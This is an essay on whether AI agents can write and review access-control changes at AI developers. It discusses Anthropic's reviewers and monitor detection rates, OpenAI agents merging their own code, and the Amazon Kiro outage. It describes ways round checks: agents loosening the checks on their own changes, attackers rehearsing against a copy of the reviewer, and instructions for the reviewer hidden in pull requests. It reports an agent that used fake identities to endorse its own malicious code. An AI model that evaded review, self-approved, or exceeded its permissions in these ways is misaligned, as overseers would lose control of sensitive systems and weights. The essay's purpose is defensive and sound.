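The AI models that Anthropic wants to use to search its records for worrying behaviour also write most of its code. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

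Growth on this scale makes it nearly impossible for people to read every change. If a colleague needed 20 minutes in 2024 to read what one engineer produced in a day, reading 45 times as much code would take 15 hours, so reviewers would have to skim or leave most changes waiting.

The filing's figures are hard to convert exactly into reviewing time. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, which is a much lower figure. Because the lower figure is for a typical engineer and the higher one is an average, output did not necessarily rise more than fivefold in three months.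 Even an eightfold increase in code would turn 20 minutes of reading into 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Access files are a small part of this code and need not grow at the same rate. A company whose engineers write 45 times as much software does not need 45 times as many readers of `weights-prod`. Access changes may still become more frequent, because each new AI agent needs its own permissions. Suppose a company used to merge 20 access changes a week, each taking ten minutes to review. If that number grew 45-fold, reviewing all 900 would take 150 hours a week, or nearly four full-time reviewers, which a company that spends billions on its models could afford. The volume of AI-written code is therefore a strong argument against having people read all of it, but they could still review every access change if the access files are kept separate from the rest.

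### AI review at Anthropic

By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes in its sensitive repositories, especially changes to less sensitive files. Claude also sped up the second review required when an author makes a minor update to an approved pull request. However, someone could use a minor update to widen access, for example by replacing `training` with `training-all`. Anthropic did not say whether Claude could approve such an update on its own.

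By February 2026, Anthropic also had a Claude model automatically check proposed changes, mainly those to infrastructure code. The model looked for common errors, obvious security flaws, and mismatches between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. In the earlier "Delete unused policies" pull request, a model that also received a list of who would gain access could report that the deletion lets 40 contractors read the weights. Without the list, it would have no more information than a human reading the diff. Anthropic has not published how many mismatches the model catches.

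Anthropic released a more thorough reviewer as a product on March 9, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers* (2026). Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and post the rest as comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. The agents cannot approve a change, and Anthropic says approval is "still a human call".

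Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, but that figure measures false alarms, not missed bugs. The system also found less in small changes, with findings on 31% of pull requests under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines. Small changes may contain fewer bugs, but most access changes are small, so the results for large pull requests are of little help here.

In Anthropic's best example, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. An error like that becomes obvious as soon as users cannot sign in, but an overly broad grant of access breaks nothing. An AI reviewer therefore has to check whether the permission fits its purpose, rather than whether the system will still work.

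A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. Reviewing 20 access changes a week would cost at most $500, cheap enough to do in addition to human review.

The closest published measurement of detection concerns a different system at Anthropic, a supervisor model that examines a sample of what Claude Code does on employees' machines. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks in simulated sessions. It also caught all 37 attacks in a UK AI Security Institute test set about infrastructure code, but those were simple attacks generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. That test set is also so small that a supervisor that missed 8% of such attacks would still catch all 37 about one time in twenty.

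The test left out a second model that discards common false alarms from the supervisor's roughly 10,000 weekly alerts. If that model discards a real attack, the researcher who reads the remaining summaries never learns of it. A developer that uses a similar filter on an AI access reviewer's output should test the reviewer and the filter together.

### Agents that merge their own changes at OpenAI

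One team at OpenAI has gone much further than Anthropic did with its reviewer. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes all the code. Three engineers started the project in August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. In five months, the project produced about a million lines of code through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or some 670 lines per request. Each engineer's agents completed an average of 3.5 requests a day, so an engineer who reviewed all of them would have to read more than 2,000 lines a day.

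Engineers may review pull requests but do not have to, and the team has moved almost all of this work to agents. An agent reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they all approve it. Agents often merge their own changes, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo's justification is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents work much faster than people can read.

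That reasoning suits a product whose bugs the team can fix the same day, but not `weights-prod`, because correcting a mistake there cannot recover weights that have already been copied. Lopopolo says nothing about roles, grants or cloud permissions, and warns that the results depend on how the team built this repository. The account therefore does not show that OpenAI lets agents approve access to weights or training systems.

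When agents write everything, one agent can quickly gain control of both a change and the checks on it. Codex also wrote the team's automated checks, release tools and scripts for managing the repository. In an access repository, the same arrangement would let one agent add `evals` to the access file, loosen the check file that blocks the grant, and approve both edits. A developer that applied this method to access rules would have to keep the agents' accounts off the bypass list and stop the agents from editing the checks on their own changes.

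The team's method of saving human attention would suit access rules. When people notice a recurring mistake, they have Codex turn the correction into an automatic check whose error message includes instructions for the next agent to fix the problem. For example, after an owner of the weights rejects a project-wide grant, an agent could write a Rego rule against such grants. The owner would then review one rule instead of looking for the same mistake in every later change.

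### Working code with the wrong permissions

Whether an AI model can write access rules well depends on what counts as success. Suppose an engineer asks a model to give `evals` reading access to `weights-prod`. The model could produce any of these drafts:

| Draft | Valid syntax | Plan succeeds | Correct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a closing bracket | No | No | Nobody can tell yet |
| Looks up a bucket that does not exist | Yes | No | Nobody can tell yet |
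| Grants `roles/storage.admin` | Yes | Yes | No, since the group could also delete the weights |
| Grants `roles/storage.objectViewer` | Yes | Yes | Only if the 40 contractors should have access too |

Terraform reports the first two errors itself, and the model can use the error message to try again. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) measured how well this works with Claude 3.5, now an old model. On a benchmark of Terraform tasks, 79.7% of the model's files had valid syntax on the first attempt, and all of them did within seven attempts. The test checked only syntax, so a file that made every bucket public could have passed.

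*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) is closer to the work of maintaining access files. A model receives an existing codebase and a written instruction, and edits the code. Tests check whether the edit creates the right resources, sets the right permissions and connects the parts correctly. The published scores cover models as old as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

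The choice of tests matters more than the score. A test that only checks whether `evals` can read the bucket would pass the draft with `roles/storage.admin`, because an administrator can also read files. A second test has to check that the group cannot delete anything, and a third has to check that nobody outside the group has gained access. Benchmarks that reward a model for getting things to run may favour broad permissions, since a broad role rarely causes a failure.

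*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven large and small models on 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud, with prompts that specified security at three levels of detail. It checked separately whether the syntax was valid, whether Terraform could compute a plan, and whether two security scanners accepted the result. Success on one measure did not reliably predict success on the others, so a developer cannot treat a successful plan as a sign that the permissions are safe.

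Scanners are also limited because they apply general rules, which don't specify who should have access at a particular company. The fourth draft in the table could pass every scanner and still admit the contractors. In Anthropic's earlier example, Claude chose a full administrator role for a task that needed only billing data. This is the third kind of error, and a program could catch it if the request stated the needed permission in a fixed format.

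These benchmarks cover Terraform and similar languages that declare infrastructure, so their results may not apply to Rego or Cedar. Errors in a check file can also be harder to notice. A Terraform block with a misspelled resource type fails immediately, but a Rego rule that searches for a misspelled type finds nothing and passes every plan. If the same model writes the rule and its tests, it may use the wrong name in both. People should therefore write some of the test cases, or take them from real plans, and hide them from the model until it has finished the rule.

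### When author and reviewer are both AI

Two-party approval works because the second party can refuse. An AI reviewer can refuse too, and it may be more attentive than a person, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggested. But its judgment may not be independent of the author's, which is the argument against counting it as the second party.

Part of the problem is that one person can control both the writer and the reviewer of a change. Suppose an engineer starts one agent to write an access change and another to review it, each with its own account. The repository may record two parties, although the engineer instructed both. An attacker who steals the engineer's account also controls both agents. In the earlier invented example with fifty engineers, requiring a second person reduced the attacker's annual chance of success from 64% to 26%. If an engineer's own agent can be the second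 party, the chance returns to 64%.

A developer can have its security team run the reviewing agent under a separate account, with instructions that people who propose access changes cannot edit. Those instructions need the same protection as the files that define the policy checks. The agent should also examine the pull request's text without obeying it, because an author can hide instructions to the reviewer in a description or comment.

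An AI author and an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes even if they are controlled separately. If both use the same model, for example, both may wrongly infer from the name of the `evals` group that it contains only employees. A model from another company might make different mistakes, though it may have been trained on much of the same public code. Giving the reviewer the group's full membership list would probably help more than switching models.

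An attacker can also practise against an AI reviewer, which is impossible with a human colleague. Suppose the reviewer misses 9% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's supervisor did with the simulated attacks, and the attacker has a private copy with the same instructions. If each version of a change has an independent 9% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 20 versions has an 85% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then submit only that one. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and the attacker might not know the instructions. But Anthropic's pilot test does not show how the supervisor would perform against an attacker who practises, because its most realistic part consisted of five real sessions that people had edited by hand, and the editors did not refine their attacks against a monitor.

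Agents can also copy mistakes from earlier changes. Lopopolo observed that Codex copied existing patterns in its repository, including poor ones. In an access repository, one agent might give a test program an administrator role to finish a task. If that change merges, later agents can treat it as normal, so a developer should quickly remove a bad grant from the current files.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help if none has a specific job. They could all comment on the Terraform code without any of them checking who belongs to `evals`. One remedy is to give a single agent written duties, such as listing everyone who gains access and refusing to pass a change when that list is incomplete. The person who operates that agent still controls its decision.

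A human approver can also resist pressure from an AI author. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in July 2026, an agent used fake identities to endorse its own malicious code in a public project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### The role behind Amazon's Kiro incident

AI agents with overly broad permissions can cause harm without writing an access change. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, and engineers had let AI tools make changes on their own, with an operator's permissions and no mandatory review by a colleague.

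Amazon disputed this account in a statement that TechTarget dates to February 20, 2026. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change its settings.

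The two accounts disagree about how far the AI tool was at fault, but both describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage. But a person might have hesitated before deleting a live system, while an agent with a task to finish may use any permission it has. Developers therefore need to give agents narrower roles than those of the engineers who start them. If an agent uses the engineer's own account, there is no separate grant for anyone to review.

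Amazon responded with "mandatory peer review for production access" and other safeguards. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The rule might not have stopped Kiro if another agent could act as the peer, and a colleague who approves the engineer's access might not know that an agent will use it.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

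Few people propose excluding AI systems from access changes entirely. The practical proposals differ in which decisions they leave to people, and each depends on evidence that developers have mostly not published.

| What the AI system does | What people do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a role for a request | Confirm the choice and approve access | How often the suggested role is broader than the task needs |
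| Writes or comments on access changes | Approve every change | Whether people catch more planted changes with the comments than without |
| Approves removals of access | Approve additions | Proof that an edit gives nobody new access, and a count of mistaken removals |
| Approves routine additions to less sensitive resources | Set the limits and approve everything else | The miss rate for planted changes, including ones the attacker has practised |

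OpenAI's AccessManager used the first arrangement in 2024, and Anthropic's code reviewer uses the second. The second is the safest starting point for `weights-prod` because the AI system can add a warning but cannot open access. It could still make reviewers less careful, and if they approve every change that has no warning, the decision depends on the AI system. A developer can test this by planting harmful changes, showing reviewers the AI comments on a random half, and comparing how many they catch in each half. A comment that lists who gains access would leave the reviewer more to judge than one that says "no problems found".

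Letting AI approve removals would save time when agents search for unused grants. But deleting a line can widen access, as deleting the deny policy did for the contractors. A program should therefore compare everyone's effective permissions before and after the edit, and send the change to a person if anyone gains a permission. Emergency accounts and the pipeline's own permissions should be exempt from automatic removal.

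Automatic approval of additions needs much stronger evidence. A developer could first run the AI reviewer for several months without letting its decisions take effect, and compare them with what people decided. Agreement alone would prove little, because nearly all real changes are harmless, so the developer would also need to plant harmful ones. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of harmful changes like those planted, the developer would need to plant about 300, and the reviewer would have to catch every one. The developer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the reviewer's instructions, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

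Even a very good score would not justify letting an agent approve its own access or change the rules that restrict it. Europa Press reported that Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy update to keep people in charge of that work. Human approval of agents' access to weights and training systems would be a concrete part of such a policy. A developer can test the restriction by having an agent's account propose a harmless addition to its own permissions in a test repository, approve it and try to merge it. The merge should fail even if every AI reviewer has approved the change.
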